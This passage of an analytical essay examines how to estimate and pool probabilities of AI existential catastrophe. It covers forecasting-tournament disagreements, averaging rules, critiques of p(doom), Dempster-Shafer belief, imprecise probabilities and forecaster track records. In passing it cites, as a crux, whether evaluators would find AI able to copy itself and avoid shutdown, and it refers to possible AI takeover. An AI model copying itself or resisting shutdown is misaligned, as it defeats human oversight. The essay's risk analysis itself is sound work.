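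Uncertainty about independent steps doesn't lower that average either, because the mean of the products equals the product of the means. At a reader's request, Bates multiplied the plain averages for the six steps and got 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's mean. His earlier 18.7% was higher because he had averaged the answers to each step by their odds, which gives extra weight to answers like 99%.

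Bates replied to such objections that he cared more about the whole distribution than about any summary of it. He compared relying on averages to stocking trousers with 1.97 legs because a few customers have lost a leg. But a shopkeeper can order different trousers for different customers, while a government that doesn't know which world it is in has to choose one policy for all the possible worlds. Bates's case for more research into which world we live in is stronger. He thought the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power.

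Another weakness of the simulation is that it treats a person's answers to the six steps as unrelated. Suppose an optimist gives every step 10% and a pessimist gives every step 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If their answers are mixed at random, the mean falls to 2.6%. Of the 64 possible combinations, 62 represent imaginary people who agree with the optimist on some steps and the pessimist on the rest.

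The effect also appears in Bates's data, though real respondents disagree less neatly. When he kept each person's six answers together, the mean rose from 9.65% to about 17%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. The geometric mean also depends heavily on a few very low answers. When he removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, it rose to about 7%.

Even a perfect simulation of this kind couldn't establish which sort of world we probably live in. If all 42 people had given the same answer to every step, the simulation would have shown no spread, even though each of them might have believed that the risk is either tiny or enormous, depending on how hard alignment is. Bates treats the spread he found as a range of possible worlds, but it comes from disagreement among his respondents, some of whom may simply have reasoned badly.

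### Two groups that could not persuade each other

Bates was also pooling when he combined many people's answers into one. The choice of pooling rule is easier to examine with only two opinions. In the 2023 follow-up to the forecasting tournament, the median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried participants. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

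Rosenberg and colleagues ran the project to find out why thoughtful people disagreed so much. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. Participants debated online and held regular one-to-one calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

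By the end, each group could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. Yet the sceptics' estimate had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen only from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

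The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, the answer would on average close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between their estimates. Sceptics said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would influence them more than theory, while the questions that mattered most to the worried group were about progress on alignment.

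The groups agreed about more than you would expect from their headline figures. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

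Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. If the groups start from such different assumptions, more shared evidence may not quickly bring them to agree.

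### Is the pooled estimate 10% or 1.7%?

The plain average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. To average the log odds instead, convert each probability to odds, multiply them and take the square root:

pooled odds = √(odds₁ × odds₂)

A probability of 0.12% means odds of about 832 to 1 against, and 20% means 4 to 1 against. The square root of 832 × 4 is about 58, and odds of 58 to 1 against mean a probability of 1.7%. The next table shows how each rule's result shifts when one group changes its mind.

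| Sceptics | Worried group | Plain average | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.0012% | 20% | 10.0% | 0.17% |
| 0.12% | 40% | 20.1% | 2.8% |

A hundredfold fall in the sceptics' estimate barely changes the plain average, but it cuts the other result to a tenth of its value. This matters because the sceptics' final estimates ranged from 2% to one in a million.

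*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain average for cases where one source is roughly right and you can't tell which. You can then treat each source as a possible world and apply the rule for a single decision. The plain average also doesn't move far when one person among many is unreliable. If you average log odds instead, one person who says "one in a trillion" can lower the result dramatically, and one answer of 0% makes it zero.

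One of the essay's objections to averaging log odds is that the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen. Three experts each give 50% to a different one of them and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97.5%. You could rescale the results to reach 100%, but then the estimate for A would depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C.

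Defenders of log odds reply that plain averaging discards what confident people know. One reader of the essay imagines nine people who say a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth who says one in ten. The plain average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain, while averaging the log odds gives about one in 20 million. But another reader applies the same numbers to a different case. Nine people estimate that they have a minute chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence, because the sequence is so long. The tenth looks the sequence up and finds that it occurs in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. Here the tenth person's estimate is the one to trust, and no one could tell the two cases apart from the numbers alone.

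Another attraction of averaging log odds is that, when both groups agree on the strength of new evidence, the result is the same whether you pool their estimates before or after updating. Suppose they agree that a piece of evidence is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each group should triple its odds, which takes the sceptics to 0.36% and the worried group to 43%. Averaging the log odds gives 4.9% in either order. The plain average gives 25% if you pool first and 22% if you update first, which looks inconsistent.

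You can remove the inconsistency by changing the weights you give the two groups. The worried group thought the evidence more likely to appear than the sceptics did, so once it appears you have reason to trust that group a little more. With the new weights, the plain average comes to 25% in either order.

Averaging log odds has been slightly more accurate than plain averaging on ordinary forecasts. Its mean squared error was 0.116, compared with 0.122 for plain averaging, on about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Part of this difference may arise because forecasters were too cautious and averaging log odds gives more extreme results. Accuracy on those questions is also weak evidence about how to combine 0.12% with 20% for an event in 2100.

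Sometimes neither rule is right, because a good pooling method depends on how people arrived at their numbers. In another of the essay's examples, a claim starts at 10%, and two experts find separate evidence that moves each of them to 25%. Any average of the two would be 25%, but their combined evidence justifies 50%. Sceptics and worried participants had mostly read the same arguments, so their estimates can't be combined in this way.

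Averaging log odds is most defensible when forecasters have shown good calibration and have already considered each other's views, because a very low number then probably reflects strong evidence. Plain averaging is more defensible when the numbers come from rival models of the world and somebody has to decide before learning which model is right. The two groups in 2023 seem closer to the second case, since their disagreement persisted through two months of argument and rested partly on different assumptions about how the world works.

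That would favour about 10%, but only for someone who trusts the groups equally. The organisers chose to include equal numbers of sceptics and worried participants, so the even split is not evidence about which group is more reliable. Someone who thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to have the right model should give them 90% of the weight, which makes the weighted average 2.1%.

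## Should deep uncertainty be put into a single probability at all?

Pooling the two groups' estimates can give anything from 1.7% to 10%, depending on the method. Some people conclude that governments should use none of these figures. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that one-off events can have probabilities and don't mind researchers or companies using such forecasts, but they object to basing public policy on them. In their view, a government must explain itself to the people whose freedom it restricts. If it bans the open release of AI models because of a 10% risk, it must be able to tell the people who lose from the ban where the 10% came from.

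### Three ways to justify a number

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of a probability in only three ways. She can point to past cases, derive the probability from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement because she has been right before.

Past cases become less useful for estimating probabilities as events become more unusual. An insurer's estimate for car accidents might change by 20% if it used different data. When forecasters considered whether Greece would leave the euro, they could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and each comparison suggested a different base rate. For AI extinction, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. We can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or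 keep control of it.

Even plentiful data may not help in estimating the probability of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extended the trend from a published analysis of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone, and got a chance of three in a billion over 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this estimate seriously. The trend had held over a thousandfold range of death tolls and would have to hold over a further ten-millionfold range. If it curved downwards very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

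A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can work out from them how often larger ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

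The remaining basis for a probability is the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. They argue that her record shouldn't persuade anyone, because elections and alien landings are too different. They also argue that you can't tell from a forecaster's record whether she overestimates rare events. In their example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One forecaster always gives the exact probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, you would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

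These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. If both answered the same questions, all about events that rare, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the first rule. Tests could therefore, in principle, detect a habit of overestimating rare events, but the questions would still be about something other than AI extinction, so the problem of the election forecaster remains.

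Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that p(doom) figures are guesses and suspect that they are too high, partly because of how forecasts are scored. The logarithmic scoring rule infinitely penalizes a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens, so they argue that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report one from the higher end. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, the rule rewards her for reporting the mean of her range. The mean is the right figure for a single decision, so reporting it is not a bias.

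They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". They also recommend forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects instead of extinction, because people can check those forecasts.

### Unreliability cuts both ways

A reader of the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident about it either. Yet they write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. The reader agreed that policies should be good on balance if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they should not also be good on balance if it is high.

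Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, but it is not evidence about how large the risk is. A government could follow it perfectly and still allow a disaster. They promised further arguments against restrictions in a later essay. Without those arguments, they come close to Cowen's step from "nobody knows" to "go ahead".

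Policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, and another reader pointed out that even good estimates of AI risk leave them without a natural baseline for judging this. For asteroids, the baseline is the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes. AI has no equivalent, because without human activity there would be no AI, and companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. A government therefore can't tell from a single p(doom) which policy would lower the risk. But forecasters could estimate the risk separately under each policy, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

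Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give probabilities still make predictions, only vaguer ones, such as calling a risk "negligible". They add that changes in an estimate can be informative even when its level is doubtful. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, newspapers published confident articles on both sides, while the Metaculus forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Similarly, if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down a national power grid, someone who had thought such an attack almost impossible should raise her p(doom) much more than someone who had expected it.

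This is a good defence of making and comparing forecasts, but a weaker defence of basing a costly law on one. The Ukraine forecasters could watch troops gather, and they learned within weeks whether they had been right. Someone who raises her p(doom) from 5% to 10% after a cyberattack may never learn whether the change was justified.

### A percentage sounds like a measurement

Most critics who wrote after Evan Hubinger's September 2026 post focused on how the public would understand his number. Shendruk argued that "10%" adds authority to a claim that rests only on the speaker's reputation, and that pooling many such figures produces "a single baseless number". In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) contrasted AI researchers with COVID-19 epidemiologists, who had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to work from. He thinks AI researchers should explain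 how things could go wrong and leave out the percentage.

Wright (2026), in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, reports that Hubinger had previously put the chance of existential risk from AI at around 80%. This doesn't necessarily contradict "greater than 10%" for human extinction within a decade, because existential risk is a broader category than extinction and the 80% estimate has no stated deadline. But few readers of the September post could have guessed that its author had once given such a high figure.

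In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) explains why people misunderstand probability estimates of AI catastrophe. Most percentages they hear from experts, such as the chance of rain or the odds of surviving an operation, come from a known procedure. If a financial adviser told you that your savings had a 0.05% chance of being wiped out, and later admitted to guessing, you would feel misled even if the guess was sincere.

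Valentine considers four other ways to express a 20% estimate, none of them very good. A researcher could explain that there are no good models and that 20% is what she would say if forced, but people will quote only the 20%. Saying "a small but serious chance" leaves out the number. She could accurately cite a survey median, but that isn't her own view. If she says only that the risk is far too high, she conveys very little.

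Verbal estimates can be ambiguous, a problem Gold doesn't address. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, imagines engineers reporting that a crewed landing on Mars by 2050 is "unlikely". A space agency might plan differently for 5% than for 25%, so it would have to ask which they meant. Numbers don't completely solve the problem, though. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They thought that was about a thousand times too high to call optimistic.

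Harford says many predictions are small talk, or attempts to get attention or build a reputation, and he doubts that exchanging p(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. Even an accurate number may not help people decide what to do. He describes planners at a maker of mainframe computers who forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think about what form it would take. Even if their forecast had been exactly right, it wouldn't have helped them foresee laptops and game consoles. In the same way, a government with a correct p(doom) of 5% still wouldn't know whether to guard against a rogue AI, an engineered virus or a gradual loss of control. But the size of a risk still matters for deciding how much to spend on it, just as the computer company needed to know total demand as well as what kind of machines people would buy.

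### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a mathematical alternative to a single probability called Dempster-Shafer theory. It separates randomness from ignorance. How a die will land is random even if you know the die perfectly, whereas not knowing what is on its faces is ignorance. Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance. In one study he cites, AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but nobody knows how far real leaders would defer to such advice.

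His main example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so your *belief* that the next roll will be a star is 1/6, or 17%. At least two faces are blank, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6, or 67%. The difference reflects your ignorance of the three unseen faces. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the faces you have seen have stars.

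For AI, Lohn describes an expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1: her certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), her certainty that it won't (N), and her ignorance (I). Then

belief = C  
plausibility = C + I = 1 − N  
probability = C / (C + N)

A person who says "25%" could mean very different things. The table gives Lohn's two main readings, the die, and a third reading in which the speaker uses the language of probability to report a belief.

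| Case | [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A star on the die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| "25%", with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| "25%", with almost total ignorance | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| "25%", meant as a belief | [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, the expert has strong evidence against catastrophe, while in the third she has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker would want to know which she meant, so Lohn suggests also asking her how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

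The questions are useful, but the formula for probability is doubtful. It ignores I, which amounts to assuming that the unknown part would turn out like the known part. In the last row, an expert with modest evidence for catastrophe and none against it gets a probability of 100%. If the ignorance is split evenly between the two outcomes, her probability is 62.5%, and the expert in the third row goes from 25% to about 50%. With so much ignorance, the probability depends mostly on the rule used to convert ignorance into probability.

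Lohn also uses the three numbers to examine the disagreement between the sceptics and the worried group, who began at 0.1% and 25%. In principle, both groups could have the same 0.05% belief in catastrophe, if the sceptics' numbers were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe. Lohn doubts this happened, because the worried group also found the arguments for catastrophe more convincing, but nobody asked the participants the questions that would settle it.

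Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose two experts with independent evidence assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe. If each leaves the rest unassigned because they have no evidence against catastrophe, their combined belief in catastrophe rises to 32%. If each instead assigns the rest to survival, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on survival with 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the other weights, so the belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or about 4%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the belief is 3% and the plausibility is 32%.

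The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that Dempster's rule can give absurd answers when experts disagree strongly. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that people will keep AI under control, another is 99% certain that governments will halt its development first, and each gives catastrophe the remaining 1%. Catastrophe is the only outcome that both consider possible, so the rule assigns it a probability of 100%.

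Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange and conflicting results, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. He says his main aim is clearer communication. His method helps with that, but policymakers must still decide how to act, because a belief of 0.1% seems to justify doing nothing and a plausibility of 99.7% seems to justify almost anything.

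### One person as a committee

Philosophers have studied another alternative, which represents a person's view with a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has an exact probability for everything, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' probabilities of AI catastrophe range from 1% to 30%, the person thinks catastrophe is less likely than a coin landing heads, but has no opinion on whether it is more likely than rolling a six. As early as 1921, John Maynard Keynes argued that some probabilities have no numerical value, according to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

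This differs from the second-order curve in the previous section because the members have no weights. If they did, she could average them into a single number.

One argument for using sets of probabilities comes from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability justifies both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. A set of probabilities can explain both if we think of it as a committee whose members agree that red has a one-third chance but give estimates for blue that range from zero to two-thirds. A cautious person may then prefer the bet with known odds in each case.

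The difficulty comes when the members disagree about what to do. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, a precaution that costs 10 would prevent it, and the committee's estimates run from 0.1% to 40%. Members with estimates above 10% want the precaution, and the others don't. One rule, from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits any option that at least one member considers best, so it permits both here. Another rule compares the worst expected result of each option, and recommends the precaution because a loss of 10 is better than an expected loss of 40. But it would also recommend a precaution that cost 39, because it depends only on the most pessimistic member's estimate.

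The philosopher Adam Elga thinks rationality requires a single probability rather than a range. He imagines two bets on a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If your probabilities for heads range from 0% to 100%, each bet is favourable on some of them and unfavourable on others, so it seems you may refuse both. But taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one, because the first is favourable if heads is less than 60% likely and the second if it is more than 40% likely.

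Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga hadn't ruled out every decision rule for sets of probabilities, and Elga later acknowledged that some rules do forbid refusing both bets. Those rules have counterintuitive results in other cases. Seamus Bradley, who defends using sets and has applied them to climate policy, concludes that decisions under severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult. A defender can say that the difficulty is real and that a single number only hides it. But a government still has to choose a policy, and a set of probabilities may not be enough to determine which one.

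It is also hard to learn from evidence if you start with a very wide set of probabilities. Suppose your set runs from 0% to 100%, and you find evidence that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. You triple the odds for every probability in the set, but 0% stays at 0%, 100% stays at 100%, and the others still fill the range between them, so your set would be the same even after a thousand such pieces of evidence.

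You can avoid this by leaving out the extremes, but then where you set the limits matters a great deal. After ten independent pieces of such evidence, a member of the set that started at 1% reaches 99.8%, while one that started at one in a million reaches only 5.6%. Choosing the lowest member can therefore be as arbitrary as choosing a single number, and nearly as important.

Learning something can even widen a set of probabilities. Someone writes a claim you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. She then paints over the marks that show which side is heads. Before she tosses the coin, your credence in heads is exactly 50%. It lands with the claim face up. You now know that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so your credence in heads ranges from 0% to 100%. The same would have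 happened if the denial had landed face up, so you could have known before looking at the coin that doing so would leave you less certain.

### Every choice implies some odds

People who prefer a single probability, often called Bayesians, reply that nobody can avoid giving one in practice. A government that declines to pay 10 units to prevent a loss of 100 is acting as if the risk were below 10%, and if it pays, it is acting as if the risk were above 10%. Refusing to discuss the number doesn't change this, and makes it harder to notice if the government's policies imply 0.01% in one department and 20% in another.

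Bayesians also reject the idea that giving a precise number means claiming precise knowledge. Alexander gives the example of a fair coin, a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction, and an unidentified process with two outcomes arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". The probability of heads is 50% in all three cases, though you know much less about the last process than about the first coin. The number describes the balance between the outcomes, and you can ask separately how much evidence supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him, but they don't think such a number is enough to justify a law.

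The argument from choice is weaker than it may seem. Declining the precaution is consistent with any estimate from 0% to 10%, and it may not reflect an estimate at all, since the government might lack the money or the legal power. Having to choose also doesn't give the government any evidence about the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person with a single probability must find at least one side of every bet acceptable, even on a coin she knows nothing about. It seems just as reasonable to decline both sides. A government doesn't have that option with AI, because it must either restrict AI or leave it unrestricted.

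Pressure to give a probability can also distort the estimate. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and feels it would be arrogant to be 99% confident that there won't be one, so he says 5%. Scientists' best estimate is about 0.007%, some 700 times lower. Ed assumed that because he was unsure of the probability, it couldn't be tiny. Someone who gives AI catastrophe 5% only out of modesty makes the same mistake, although scientists can't supply a correct figure to compare hers with.

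Katja Grace, the first author of the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks it is wrong to dismiss estimates for being subjective. In a 2026 essay on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, rather than argue this point, she asks how society makes subjective estimates usable in other areas. Investors consider the possibility that a company will go bankrupt, even though this can't happen often enough for anyone to calculate a frequency. If a share would be worth $100 if the company survived and nothing if it failed, a 5% chance of failure should take about $5 off the price. Banks and managers take that exact price seriously, although the 5% is a guess.

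A commenter replied that traders lose money when they are wrong, while researchers who state a p(doom) don't. This difference is important, and a market on extinction couldn't remove it, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

Grace's question has answers besides markets. A criminal court can send someone to prison on the judgement of twelve jurors, who have no frequencies to rely on and stake no money. People accept the verdict largely because of the procedure, in which both sides present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. A public inquiry could similarly test estimates of AI risk by making forecasters defend their reasons. That would partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that every forecast come with a clear account of its evidence and method. But a fair procedure can't create missing evidence. A jury that remains unsure must acquit, whereas governments have no agreed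 rule for what to do about AI if the inquiry ends in doubt.

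## Can track records show whose low estimate to trust?

Comparing track records is a poor way to choose between a forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance and one who gives it 5%, because rare events usually don't happen, whichever forecaster is right. It works well for weather forecasters, who make hundreds of forecasts a year.

### Telling 5% from 1%

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions about rare events. One always says 5%, the other always says 1%, and one of them is right. Each time an event happens, the odds that the 5% forecaster is right are multiplied by five, because the event was five times as likely if the true figure is 5%. Each time an event doesn't happen, those odds are multiplied by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so it takes about 39 questions without an event to cancel out one event.

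Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives the average evidence from one question in favour of the right forecaster:

if 5% is right: 0.05 × ln(5) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.0413  
if 1% is right: 0.01 × ln(1/5) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 0.0247

Telling 5% from 1% with odds of 20 to 1 takes about 73 questions on average if 5% is right, and about 121 if 1% is right. These figures come from dividing ln(20), about 3.00, by the average evidence per question. Telling 5% from 2% takes about 184 questions if 5% is right, and about 247 if 2% is right.

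The questions also have to be independent, because twenty questions about the same election are closer to one question than to twenty. Few forecasters have answered 121 independent questions about events this rare, and there are no resolved cases for human extinction. Evidence about which forecasters are right therefore has to come from their forecasts of other things.

### One gold medal

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament, 38 now have known answers. One was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

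Both groups thought AI was unlikely to win gold, but the experts gave it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If you had trusted the groups equally and assumed that one of them had the right model, your odds should now be 3.7 to 1 in favour of the experts, or about 79%. If you had favoured the superforecasters by 9 to 1, you should still favour them, but only by 2.4 to 1. If AI had failed to win gold, the evidence would have favoured the superforecasters by only 1.07 to 1.

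If you used this trust to weight the two groups' medians for extinction by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, the average would be about 1.7% with equal trust and 2.4% after the olympiad. One surprising result can change your mind about which group to believe while moving your estimate by less than a percentage point.

Also, people quote the olympiad result because it was so surprising. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 2.3% to each of 38 independent events would have a 59% chance of seeing at least one happen. But the other AI results went the same way. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened, and adds three tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

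| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold level at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

Language models improved faster than expected at almost everything, and anyone who didn't foresee that would have missed all four of these results. Multiplying the last column would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but that calculation requires the results to be independent. The true weight of the evidence is probably much closer to that of one result than to 65 to 1.

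Experts did worse than superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology. They may simply have been optimistic about their own subjects, which happened to make their forecasts more accurate on AI.

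Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended current trends. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

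The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found that all the correlations were close to zero. If the most accurate quarter had also been the least worried, that would have been some reason to trust low estimates. Because so few questions had resolved, luck accounts for much of anyone's score and could hide a weak relationship. The tournament therefore hasn't shown that skill is irrelevant, but it doesn't support the claim that better forecasters have settled the question either.

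More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd made a broader comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He scored his own predictions and those of superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders against actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

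| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
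| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd explains that AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last or fall back to the old one. He often forecast something halfway between the two, which was too low because the faster trend continued. Assuming that unusual growth will slow down is usually right, so this habit may have helped superforecasters on other questions.

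Todd's comparison is a limited test of forecasters because he chose which forecasts to include, and they all cover one period in which AI accelerated. Anyone who always predicted faster progress than others expected would have scored well, whether or not they understood why. This is one reason the extreme scenario *AI 2027* scores well. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

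Most forecasters were right about one important thing. They expected little visible effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been much.

### Do errors about AI progress carry over to catastrophe?

Forecasters gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance, and it happened. That miss doesn't justify multiplying their estimate of extinction by 43, the factor that would turn 2.3% into 100%. A forecast of catastrophe depends on when powerful AI arrives and on what it does after that, and the AI results are evidence about the first of these.

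The superforecasters' estimate rose about fourfold when the tournament organisers told them to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, so correcting a mistake about timing could raise it by about that much. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, and faster progress in mathematics does little to settle that remaining disagreement.

Success at predicting AI progress may not make someone much better at estimating the risk of catastrophe. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good records on AI earned them by taking trend lines seriously, and that politics, geopolitics and culture will increasingly decide how AI turns out. Her example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical forecasts mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and later become agents, but its political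 and cultural forecasts mostly didn't. Kokotajlo put the risk from power-seeking AI at 65% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, and his record supports the technical steps in that estimate better than the steps about how people respond.

The economic forecasts favour the sceptics, who underestimated what AI could do but were right that the world would change slowly in response. This matters because a catastrophe would be a change in the world, not just in what AI can do. The worried group can answer that AI's effect on GDP depends on millions of firms adopting it, while a takeover might need only one system. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on a theory of how takeovers would happen, which no track record has tested.

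It is also unclear whether faster progress makes catastrophe more or less likely once powerful AI arrives. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but AI systems that are better at research than anyone expected might also be better at finding ways to keep AI safe. The errors about progress are a good reason to raise a low estimate that depends on powerful AI being far away, but only a weak reason to raise one that depends on trusting people to handle it well.

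### Asking the machines

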